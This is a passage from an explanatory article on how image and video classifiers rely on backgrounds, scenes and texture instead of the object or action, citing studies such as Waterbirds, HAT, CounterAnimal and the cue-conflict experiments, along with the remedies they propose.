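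The loss in accuracy shrank to 6 points on UCF-101 and 5 on Kinetics. It was under one point for about 40% of the UCF-101 classes and 35% of the Kinetics classes. A dog in the frame was enough to identify "walking with dog", while push-ups and juggling still lost accuracy. These figures are upper limits on what the real movement contributed, since a better invented clip might have reduced the loss further. They apply to C3D, which is old and weak by current standards.

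### Actions without their props

Mime provides the opposite test because the movement is present but the usual place and objects are missing. Weinzaepfel and Rogez collected 713 clips of mimed actions, covering 50 of the Kinetics labels. Some clips show mime artists on stage, and others show people fooling about, such as footballers celebrating a goal by pretending to bowl. The collectors kept only clips in which a person could recognise the action, although they knew which action they were looking for.

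A 3D network trained on Kinetics labelled 8.6% of the mimes correctly, though the same kind of network had reached 74.5% on Kinetics. It labelled the footballers' bowling "shooting goal". When someone mimed playing the piano on a table covered with a cloth, it chose "massage back", apparently because the table resembled a massage table. The same design using optical flow classified the piano mime correctly and reached 11.8% overall. A network that used only features from a body-pose detector did best, at 14.2%, although it reached just 32.8% on Kinetics.

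Scene and object bias don't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Mime artists exaggerate, and all the networks did much worse on them than on other people. Kinetics also has separate labels for eating various foods, which are hard to distinguish when there is no food. When Weinzaepfel and Rogez cut the label list from 400 to the 50 that occur in the mimes, the pose network's accuracy rose to 25.1%.

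The pattern within the mimes is better evidence of bias. On the 584 clips that showed no relevant object or place, the ordinary 3D network fell to 4.5%, while the pose network stayed at 12.7%. The ordinary network did beat the pose network on actions with small objects or none, such as brushing teeth. A toothbrush is barely visible in the training clips, so the ordinary network had to learn from the hands and face.

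### A background swap, step by step

Videos of mimed actions are rare and slow to collect. *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation* (Chung, Wu and Russakovsky, 2022) introduced HAT, a toolkit that automatically turns ordinary clips, such as one of someone bending backwards, into clips in which the action and setting conflict.

1. A segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to the person in every frame, and the software cuts them out.
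2. The software picks another action at random, say snowmobiling, and then a random clip of it.
3. It removes the people from the snowmobiling clip, and an inpainting network fills the holes with plausible background.
4. It pastes the person bending backwards into the emptied snow scene, frame by frame.
5. The classifier under test labels the result. The software records whether the answer is the person's action, the background's action or something else.

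The pasted figure must be large enough to recognise and small enough to leave some background, so the toolkit uses only clips in which people fill 5–50% of every frame. Of the 19,877 Kinetics validation clips, 5,631 qualified. Chung and colleagues made three composites from each qualifying clip.

Cutting and pasting damages the video, so the test has to separate the effect of that damage from the effect of the new setting. The toolkit therefore also makes composites whose background comes from another clip of the same action. Suppose that, of 1,000 clips, the classifier correctly labels 750 in their original form, 600 with a same-action background, and 170 with a background from a different action. The fall from 75% to 60% reflects rough edges and other damage, and the further fall to 17% comes from the change of setting. If the classifier also gave 300 of the last group the background's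 label, the new setting both removed a helpful cue and led the classifier to a wrong answer.

Chung and colleagues ran the test on 74 networks trained on Kinetics. On average, the networks labeled 16.8% of the randomly swapped clips with the person's action and 29.5% with the background's action. The labels for the remaining 53.7% matched neither.

A second measure divides a model's accuracy on clips from which the toolkit has removed the people by its accuracy on the originals. TimeSformer, a video transformer, scored 53.9% without people and 78.0% with them, a ratio of 0.69. The most accurate network in the comparison, a 3D network first trained on 65 million social-media videos, scored 59.0% and 82.4%, a ratio of 0.72. More data and higher accuracy had not reduced its dependence on the background. However, the toolkit counts anything a person holds as background, so a mug stays in the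 clip and still suggests drinking coffee. These ratios therefore overstate how much the models rely on the setting.

Networks that took frames from across the whole clip kept slightly less of their accuracy when people were removed from the video than networks that took frames close together (67.5% against 70.3% for one design). Swap tests on newer models in 2025 still found background bias in all of them, including CLIP, but found less in models that take video and answer in text.

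### Training a network to ignore the place

Choi and colleagues tried to remove scene bias during training by adding two terms to the usual loss. For the first, they attached a small second classifier to the embedding and trained it to name the place. The main network trains to get the action right and to make this second classifier fail:

$$L = L_{\text{action}} - 0.5\,L_{\text{place}}$$

Training reverses the sign of the place classifier's gradients before they reach the main network, so an update that would help identify a baseball field hinders it instead. Kinetics has no place labels, so the researchers used an existing place network's scores as targets.

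The second term applies to clips in which a detector has found the people and covered them. With the people hidden, the network should not favour any action, so training maximises the entropy of its softmax scores, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, which is highest when all labels score the same. For the invented three-label classifier, scores of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 have an entropy of about 0.52, while three equal scores have an entropy of 1.10.

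The researchers trained a 3D network on about 76,000 Kinetics clips covering 200 actions, with and without the extra terms. The terms reduced the place classifier's accuracy from 29.7% to 2.9%, compared with 0.3% for guessing. The researchers then trained each version further on other collections. The extra terms raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on UCF-101, from 53.6% to 56.7% on HMDB-51 (a collection of 51 everyday and sporting actions) and from 18.0% to 20.5% on Diving48. On HMDB-51, the place term alone gave most of the gain.

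The relative gain was largest where the setting reveals least about the action, as one would expect if the network had learned more about movement. The correlation between gain and scene bias was −0.896, but it is based on seven data points from three collections, and six of the seven are alternative splits of the same two collections.

Chung and colleagues object that accuracy after further training doesn't directly measure how much a network relies on the background. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) later tested this reliance directly in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations in the Background*, using their own version of the method and other networks. They kept the people in each clip and replaced the background with an unrelated photograph, a computer-generated painting or a pattern of stripes. They also asked three people per clip whether the altered version still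 showed the labelled action, and at least two said yes for 85% of the Kinetics clips and 96% of the UCF-101 clips. Answering yes or no is easier than choosing among 400 labels, but most of the altered clips clearly still showed the action.

The networks did far worse. The accuracy of TSM, a convolutional network that passes information between neighbouring frames, fell from 94.6% on ordinary UCF-101 clips to 25.6% on the altered ones. With the method of Choi and colleagues, its accuracy on the altered clips was 19.9%. On Kinetics, the method made almost no difference. Its gains on other datasets may well be real, but these results count against the explanation that it stopped the network from using the place. One possible reason is that the embedding still contained information about the place in a form that the place classifier could not detect.

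Other methods, such as FAME, swap backgrounds during training so that the place no longer predicts the label. Li and colleagues found that this can shift the network's bias from the background to the actor's appearance. The network may then guess swimming from a swimsuit, or playing the guitar from a guitar, even in a still picture. To measure this, they repeated a single frame from each background-swapped clip, which kept the actor's appearance but removed the movement. High accuracy on these frozen clips means that the network relies on appearance. The table gives their results on Kinetics for Swin-T, a small video transformer.

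| Training method | Ordinary clips | New background | New background, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 74.0% | 41.7% | 18.2% |
| Method of Choi and colleagues | 72.2% | 42.3% | 21.5% |
| FAME | 73.8% | 48.8% | 21.3% |
| StillMix | 73.9% | 44.1% | 5.5% |

FAME improved accuracy on new backgrounds by seven points, but accuracy on the frozen clips rose too, which suggests that some of the gain came from clothes and equipment.

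Li and colleagues propose a method called StillMix. They train an image network to predict the action from single frames and collect the frames on which it is most confident, such as a golf course from which it predicts "golf swinging". When training the video classifier, they blend one of these frames into a clip of any action, $\lambda \times \text{clip} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{frame}$, and keep the clip's own label. The golf course then appears behind many different actions, so it no longer predicts any of them. Nobody has to identify the misleading cue in advance, whether it is a lawn, a helmet or a guitar.

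StillMix cut accuracy on the frozen clips to 5.5%, but the network still lost about 30 points when the background changed. StillMix raised accuracy on real clips from rare settings only modestly, from 60.2% to 62.5%. The Kinetics results come from a single training run per method. Accuracy on ordinary clips varied by less than two points between the four rows, so it alone would have been no reason to prefer any of the methods.

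### When the setting is good evidence

It is debatable whether success on a frozen clip should count as a fault. A single photograph of someone on a moving bicycle is good evidence of cycling, and people would use it. Choi and colleagues open their paper with an easy quiz in which readers guess what people hidden behind blocks are doing. Weinzaepfel and Rogez also call context useful, though not sufficient.

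Probability theory shows how much weight a classifier should give the setting. Suppose that, among clips filmed on tennis courts, tennis is 50 times as common as dancing, and that the movements in one such clip are 200 times as likely if the person is dancing. Together, these give odds of 4 to 1 in favour of dancing, so a classifier can rightly use the court as evidence and still reach the right answer. Now suppose that the classifier learned little about movement in training, and treats the same movements as only 5 times as likely if the person is dancing. It then puts the odds at 10 to 1 in favour of tennis. Its estimate for the court is still correct, and the error comes from giving too little weight to the movements.

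The estimate for the court can also be wrong. If a sports hall hosts dance classes as often as tennis, the odds from the setting are 1 to 1, and a classifier that still uses the 50 to 1 odds from its training clips will mislabel many dancers. The background swaps are an extreme case, because they make the place misleading on purpose. An operator can't tell from a low score on them how many errors to expect on ordinary footage, where tennis courts are mostly used for tennis. That depends on how often people in the footage do something unusual for the place.

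Some systems are built specifically to detect unusual events. If a camera is used to detect fights in a corridor, the setting is the same in every clip, so the classifier can distinguish a fight from ordinary walking only by what the people do.

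## Animals misread against unfamiliar backgrounds

Classifiers often learn from pictures taken by several fixed cameras, each with its own background, so they can use the background to help identify the animal. If raccoons are common at one site and coyotes at another, recognising the site narrows down the animal. That advantage disappears at a new site.

Wildlife biologists routinely face this problem with camera traps, which take pictures when triggered by heat or motion. They leave the cameras at up to hundreds of places and would like to train a classifier on pictures from a few of those places and use it at the rest. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how well this works. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest, showing 15 kinds of animal. They trained a network on pictures from ten sites, then tested it separately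 on pictures taken at the same sites on other days and on pictures from nine new sites. All the sites were in one region, so the species stayed the same.

Camera traps take pictures in short bursts, so the researchers also tried using the most confident answer from each burst. The table shows the share of wrong labels, excluding pictures without an animal.

| Input | Errors at training sites | Errors at new sites |
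|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Whole picture, most confident answer in the burst | 17.7% | 34.5% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped, most confident answer in the burst | 7.1% | 15.8% |

A developer who tested only at the training sites would have expected roughly half the errors that occurred at the new ones.

Cropping removes most of the background, and it more than halved the errors at both familiar and new sites. But the error rate at new sites was still 2.4 times the rate at familiar ones, compared with 2.2 times for whole pictures, so the background can't be the whole explanation. Cropped pictures still differ in camera angle and lighting, and some are taken with infrared while others are taken with a white flash. In one cropped picture from a new site, the network labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon, with a score of 0.84.

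Adding more training pictures from the same sites helped little. The network correctly labelled 80.6% of the cropped animals at new sites when trained on a quarter of the pictures from each training site, and 83.4% when trained on all of them. Beery and colleagues also estimate that a classifier needs about 10,000 examples of an animal to do as well at new sites as it does with 500 at familiar ones. This estimate is rough because it comes from lines fitted to widely scattered points.

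Finding an animal was easier to transfer to new sites than naming it. A detector, which draws boxes around animals, scored about 77% at training sites and 71% at new ones on a measure that combines precision and recall. When it could use the whole burst, the gap nearly closed. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) built on this difference in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, using a general animal detector everywhere and training a separate classifier for each new region on a smaller set of pictures that people still had to label. Research on the problem continues. *WildIng* (2026), a model designed for wildlife pictures from new regions, was tested on the pictures from the American Southwest and others from the African savanna.

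The best-known illustration in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* shows how Clarifai, a commercial tagging service, labelled three photographs of cows. For cows on an alpine pasture, the labels included "cow" with a score of 0.99. For cows by the sea, the top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but no animal. For the third photograph, also taken on a beach, the most specific animal label was "mammal". These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such errors occur. They also can't show that the service had learned to link cows with grass, since that would require knowing its training data.

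### How a background rule pays off in training

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset in which the link between animal and background is known exactly. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans and lakes or of forests. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear against the expected background.

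| Group | Training pictures | Label under the rule "water means waterbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | Right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | Wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | Wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | Right |

A classifier that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures (95.0%) correctly, but it would misclassify every bird in an unusual place.

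Researchers expose such a rule by calculating accuracy separately for each group and reporting the lowest figure, called the worst-group accuracy. The background rule has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further in the ordinary way. It classified every training picture correctly and averaged 97.3% on the test pictures, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

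Average accuracy barely reflects errors on waterbirds photographed on land, because it weights each group by its share of the training set and this group makes up only 1.2%. Worst-group accuracy is also limited, because it covers only the groups that someone thought of beforehand.

### Why training takes the easier cue

A result from Sagawa and colleagues suggests that the network learns the background first, even though the bird predicts the label perfectly and the background only 95% of the time. When they stopped ordinary training after a single pass through the pictures, average accuracy was already 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. The worst group must have been one of the two small ones, because failing on either large group would have pulled the average below 80%. So at that stage the network was behaving much like the background rule, at least for one kind of bird.

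Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn the simplest adequate rule. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a cue as simpler the fewer straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy possible from it. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples have values above zero and all negative ones have values below it, and four pieces if positive and negative examples alternate in five bands.

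A small invented example shows why gradient descent finds the single cut sooner. Take two labels, equally common, and a model that starts with a score of 0.5 for both. Cue A is +1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one. Cue B is 0 for negative examples, while half the positive ones have +1 and half have −1. Either cue determines the label completely. The slope of the loss for the weight on a cue is the score minus the target, multiplied by the cue's value:

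| Example | Slope for cue A | Slope for cue B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, B = +1 | (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5 | (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5 |
| Positive, B = −1 | (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5 | (0.5 − 1) × (−1) = +0.5 |
| Negative, B = 0 | (0.5 − 0) × (−1) = −0.5 | (0.5 − 0) × 0 = 0 |

Every example pushes the weight on A in the same direction, but their pushes on the weight on B cancel out. A network has to combine several units that respond to different parts of B's range to use B. By the time it could combine them, relying on A has already removed most of the loss, as relying on the tennis court did for "playing tennis".

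Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and tested larger networks by experiment. To find out which cues a trained network used, they shuffled the cues' values among the examples. Shuffling the simplest cue reduced the network to guessing, while shuffling all the others made no difference. The same happened with pictures of a handwritten digit above a vehicle. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, and the networks used only the digit.

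In another of their artificial datasets, the simple cue could give at most 95% accuracy and the complex cues 100%, roughly as in Waterbirds. The networks still relied only on the simple cue. They also gave high scores when the complex cues contradicted it, which may be one reason a shortcut can produce a confident error.

It is less certain how far this explains errors on real photographs. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that it extends beyond their constructed datasets, and it isn't obvious how to count the straight pieces needed to recognise a forest or a gull. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) criticise the earlier work for lacking a general definition of a feature, but their own rigorous treatment covers only networks with one hidden layer.

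The extreme form of the bias also depends on a perfect correlation. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, repeated the digit experiment with a second picture of varying difficulty underneath. When the digit always agreed with the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%, as Shah and colleagues would predict. When it agreed in 99% or 95% of the training pictures, the networks learned the harder cue well. Even with perfect agreement, the embedding often contained information about the harder cue that the networks' answers did not reflect. Simplicity bias therefore explains which cue dominates the answer better than it explains which cues a network learns.

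### Swapping the background of ordinary photographs

The correlation between bird type and background in Waterbirds is artificially strong, so the dataset can't show how much a network learns to use the background from ImageNet photographs. *Noise or Signal* (2020) introduced test pictures to measure this, made from ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes. One set shows the object alone on black, and another shows it against a background taken at random from a different photograph.

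Kirichenko and colleagues ran both sets through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with a new last layer for the nine classes. The network correctly labelled 92% of the objects on black backgrounds and 86% of those on random ones. A black background contains no clues about the class, so the six-point difference roughly measures how much random scenery lowers the network's accuracy. Background swaps affect video classifiers much more, but choosing among 400 actions is also much harder than choosing among nine broad classes.

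Black is itself an unusual background and may have its own effect on a network, so *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses three controls: black, white, and random noise with stronger coarse patterns than fine ones. Its main finding is that recognition declines steadily as semantic distance grows. If that holds generally, a single figure for "swapped backgrounds" depends heavily on which backgrounds the researchers chose.

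### Giving rare groups more weight

Group-robust training minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. In practice, the procedure of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group and raises it when a picture from that group has a high loss. Suppose all four weights are 0.25 and the next picture, a waterbird in a forest, has a loss of 2. With a step size of 0.1, the procedure multiplies that group's weight by $e^{0.1 \times 2}$, or 1.22, then rescales all four weights to sum to one. The group's weight rises to 0.29, so waterbirds on land have more influence on the network's next adjustments.

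By itself, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but didn't raise it at all on a collection of celebrity portraits. A large network can memorise 56 pictures, and once it has, their loss is close to zero and the procedure no longer favours them. Sagawa and colleagues therefore made memorising harder by increasing the usual penalty on large weights 10,000-fold, which brought worst-group accuracy to 84.6%. With ordinary training, the same penalty lowered it to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit every picture fails on the rare ones first.

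Adding $C/\sqrt{n}$ to the loss of each group, where $n$ is the number of its training pictures and $C$ is a tuned constant, gained another six points. The term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. It compensates for the tendency of a small group's training loss to underestimate its test loss.

The method needs a group label for every training picture, and it lowers average accuracy somewhat. In a final comparison with every method at its best settings, the average fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. If birds in the field appeared in unusual places as rarely as in the training set, an operator would see 650 errors in 10,000 pictures instead of 300. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the rare cases matter and whether they stay rare.

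### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that much of the error arises in the network's last layer. They tested networks on Waterbirds pictures and then on the same kinds of birds against plain grey. A normally trained network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% with the backgrounds and 93.7% without them. Another, whose training set contained no birds in unusual places, scored 38.4% and 94%. Both had evidently learned to recognise the birds. The networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have supplied some of that ability, but they report similar results on other data without pretraining.

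They also found that a network's raw score for a picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. For example, suppose the embedding of a waterbird in a forest contains +1 for the bird and −1 for the background. If the last layer multiplies these by weights of 1 and 2 to score "waterbird", the raw score is 1 − 2 = −1, and the network wrongly classifies the bird as a landbird. With weights of 2 and 0.5, the same embedding scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the network classifies it correctly.

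Developers therefore keep the trained network but replace its last layer, training the new one on a small set in which all groups are equally common. The background no longer predicts the label in that set, so relying on it does little to help the new layer classify the images. The first three rows below come from Sagawa and colleagues and the last two from Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
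|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| All groups sampled equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group-robust | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Ordinary, second study | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| Ordinary, then new last layer | 94.2% | 92.9% |

The two results for ordinary training differ by 11 points in the worst group, so small differences between the studies mean little. Training a new last layer works about as well as group-robust training, takes far less computation, and needs group labels only for the small balanced set.

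That set can still take a lot of work to collect. Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds into their pictures themselves, so they could balance their validation set, and Kirichenko and colleagues took their pictures from it. If 1.2% of the pictures in a real collection showed waterbirds on land, somebody would have to look through more than 8,000 to find 100.

A network can have low worst-group accuracy without having learned a background shortcut. In the grey-background experiment, the network trained only on birds against grey had no such shortcut to learn, yet it scored 75.2% in the worst group on the ordinary test pictures, about the same as the network that had learned one. Unfamiliar scenery can lower a classifier's accuracy even if the classifier has never associated that scenery with a label.

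Both remedies protect against poor performance on groups that developers have defined, but the makeup of a group can change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within Waterbirds' rare group and found that worst-group accuracy fell notably for most existing methods. Retraining the last layer also performed substantially worse in a similar test with coloured digits. These comparisons come from a paper that proposes a competing method, which held up better.

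### Whether more training data solves the problem

Training on hundreds of millions of pictures might expose a model to animals in unusual places, such as cows on beaches. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested how well CLIP models, which learn from pictures and their captions, recognize animals against different backgrounds. They collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings, and sorted them by background. For each animal, they kept only the backgrounds on which one particular CLIP model did best and worst. The resulting test set, CounterAnimal, has 13,100 photographs.

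That CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees. Other CLIP models also did worse on the unusual backgrounds.

| Network size | Training pictures | Usual background | Unusual background | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| Base | 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
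| Large | 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| Largest | 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| Large | 1 billion, strictly filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

Training on five times as many pictures made almost no difference to the smallest network in the table. Larger networks and better-filtered data halved the drop in accuracy. But unusual backgrounds still nearly doubled the largest network's error rate, from 12.4% to 23.0%, much as they did for the small networks. Wang and colleagues say their conclusions also hold under a measure that adjusts for differences in overall accuracy.

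They argue that training a model to match pictures to captions doesn't make it less likely to rely on backgrounds. If most pictures with captions mentioning polar bears show snow, the model can use the snow to match them. They also trained CLIP models on pictures in which each kind of object usually had the same background colour. These models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers, even when the captions named the colour.

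Networks trained only on ImageNet had smaller drops than many of the CLIP models, from 7.7 points for the best to 20.3 for AlexNet, a 2012 design. This comparison is hard to interpret because the test backgrounds were chosen because they had caused trouble for a CLIP model. A set selected with an ImageNet network might well favour CLIP. *From What to How* (2025), which combined errors found in CLIP with 50 known ImageNet artefacts, found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than simple linear classifiers. It also found, as Wang and colleagues did, that larger CLIP models do better.

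Researchers still use CounterAnimal, for example in *SwordBench* (2026), but work from 2025 disputes what it measures. A vulture against the sky is usually flying, while one in a tree is perched and perhaps half hidden, so the two sets of photographs differ in more than the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the animals from their surroundings before classifying them. This hardly changed the drops of about 10% and 6% for two of the CLIP models, so the background can't have been their only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture and confusion between similar species.

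Pictures made by pasting birds onto backgrounds avoid this difficulty, because the same birds can appear in both settings. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's original CLIP on Waterbirds, a set of such pictures, and found that it recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. Neither pose nor species can explain that 18-point difference, so it is good evidence that the background influenced this early model, even if the drops on CounterAnimal overstate how much it influences newer ones.

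## A cat with elephant skin: texture, shape and what networks rely on

Even without a background, a photograph of an animal contains several cues to what it is, such as the outline of the body and the texture of the skin or fur. These cues normally suggest the same animal, so a correct label doesn't show which one the network used. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which the shape and texture suggest different animals. One has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People see a cat, but ResNet-50, a convolutional network (CNN) trained on ImageNet, gave "Indian elephant" a score of 0.64, and none of its top three labels was a cat.

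### Making the pictures

The researchers had first tried black silhouettes and line drawings, which people recognised far better than networks did. But a network trained only on photographs may fail on drawings because they are unfamiliar, not because it needs texture. The researchers therefore wanted pictures that kept the general look of photographs.

The experiment started with 160 photographs of single objects on white, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bicycle and bottle, and 48 texture pictures, three per category. The animal textures were close-ups of skin or fur, while those for manufactured objects showed many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. The experiment used only source pictures that all four networks in the study labelled correctly.

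An algorithm called style transfer then combined one picture of each kind, such as a cat and elephant skin. It adjusts the pixels of a new picture until the values inside an image network meet two targets. The target from the cat photograph records the values at each position, which preserves the outline. The target from the elephant skin contains one sum for each pair of filters, found by multiplying their outputs at each position and adding the products. If one filter outputs 2, 0 and 1 at three positions and another outputs 1, 0 and 3, the sum is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 5. Rearranging the positions doesn't change the sum, so this target captures which patterns occur together but not where.

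This produced 1,280 pictures, of which 80 combined two pictures from the same category and so contained no conflict. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, then clicked on one of 16 icons. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

A ResNet-50 in a later study chose the shape label for 11.7% of the pictures and the texture label for 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%. For the other 39.9% it chose neither, and the formula ignores those pictures. Geirhos and colleagues found the following:

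| Viewer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

People still mostly chose the shape when told to ignore it and go by texture. In another control experiment, the researchers cut textures out along an object's silhouette instead of using style transfer. The networks' preference for texture was weaker with these pictures, so the strength of that preference depends partly on how the pictures are made.

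To test whether a network could learn to use shape, the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur's fur now looked like brushwork, so it no longer helped to predict "lemur". A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The preference for texture therefore comes largely from the training pictures rather than the convolutional design.

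### Labels from small patches

ImageNet rewards this preference because small details are usually enough to find the right label. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed this with networks called BagNets, which work as follows:

1. The network computes a separate embedding for each small square patch of a 224-pixel-wide picture. The patches are 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version.
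2. The last layer turns each patch's embedding into a raw score for every label.
3. The network averages each label's raw scores over all patches and applies the softmax function.

The average doesn't depend on where the patches are, so a BagNet can't use the arrangement of an object's parts. With 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2% of the picture, the correct label was still among the network's five highest-scoring labels for 87.6% of test photographs. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 93%.

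Because each patch contributes separately, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches had raised a label's score. For the tench, a large fish, these often showed fingers against a greenish background, since anglers hold up their catch for the camera. In a photograph of a cleaver, the green edges of cucumber pieces raised the score for "Granny Smith", a green apple. The model also mistook a green blanket for guacamole, which has a similar texture. VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network, mislabelled the cleaver and blanket pictures too.

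BagNets show that patches can be enough to classify an image, but an ordinary network might still use the arrangement of those patches. Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16 on pictures that kept the local patterns but scrambled the overall layout. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the pictures much harder to recognise. The researchers also masked parts of each picture, one at a time and together. In VGG-16, parts more than 30 pixels apart affected the label's score largely independently. They interacted more in deeper networks such as ResNet, so BagNets describe those networks less well.

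A network that adds up local evidence can confuse scenes that no person would. Brendel and Bethge note that, to such a network, a picture of five loose wheels contains more evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a bicycle does. The same arithmetic could link a cockfight to a car crash. Suppose a classifier averages its raw scores for "car crash" over 100 patches. In a photograph of a real crash, 30 patches of torn metal score 6 each and the rest score 0, so the average is 1.8. In a frame from a cockfight, 40 patches of dust and trouser legs score 3 each, 10 dark red patches score 6 each, and the feathers score 0. The average is again 1.8, although the two pictures may not have a single patch in common. A person would notice that the red patches belong to a bird, but the average discards that information. (These numbers are invented.)

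### What training does to the preference

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They trained networks on pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter, to name either the large letter or the small one. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

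Random cropping, a routine step in ImageNet training, turned out to favour texture. It adds variety to the training images, but a crop may contain as little as 8% of the photograph, which may show a cat's fur but not its outline. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

Changing the look of the training pictures had a larger effect. The researchers distorted the colours, added blur and noise, kept at least 64% of each photograph and trained for longer. Shape bias reached 62.2% without the use of stylised paintings, but ImageNet accuracy again fell, this time to 71.1%.

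A network that answers by texture may still have information about shape in its earlier layers. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the values inside an unchanged AlexNet. The classifiers recovered the shape label of 77.9% of the conflict pictures and the texture label of 65.6% from its convolutional layers. Much of the shape information disappeared in the layers that produce the final answer. Similarly, much of the error on Waterbirds arose in the last layer.

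### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion that Geirhos and colleagues drew from the conflict pictures. They point out that style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with the texture, and spreads the texture over the background, so it fills more of the picture than the object does. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

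Burgert and colleagues instead reduced one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories, most of which a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt the overall shape. A 6-by-6 grid disrupted local shape as well. A smoothing filter reduced texture while keeping most edges, and converting the pictures to grey removed colour. Twenty people labelled the same pictures by clicking on written category names. The table shows the remaining accuracy as a share of the original.

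| Viewer | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy after smoothing but only 28% after the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, such as the contours of an ear or a wheel, and that better training can reduce this reliance.

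The 80% and 28% figures are hard to compare directly because the treatments differed in strength. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. But a stronger blur produced similar patterns in further tests, so the difference in strength may not explain the whole gap.

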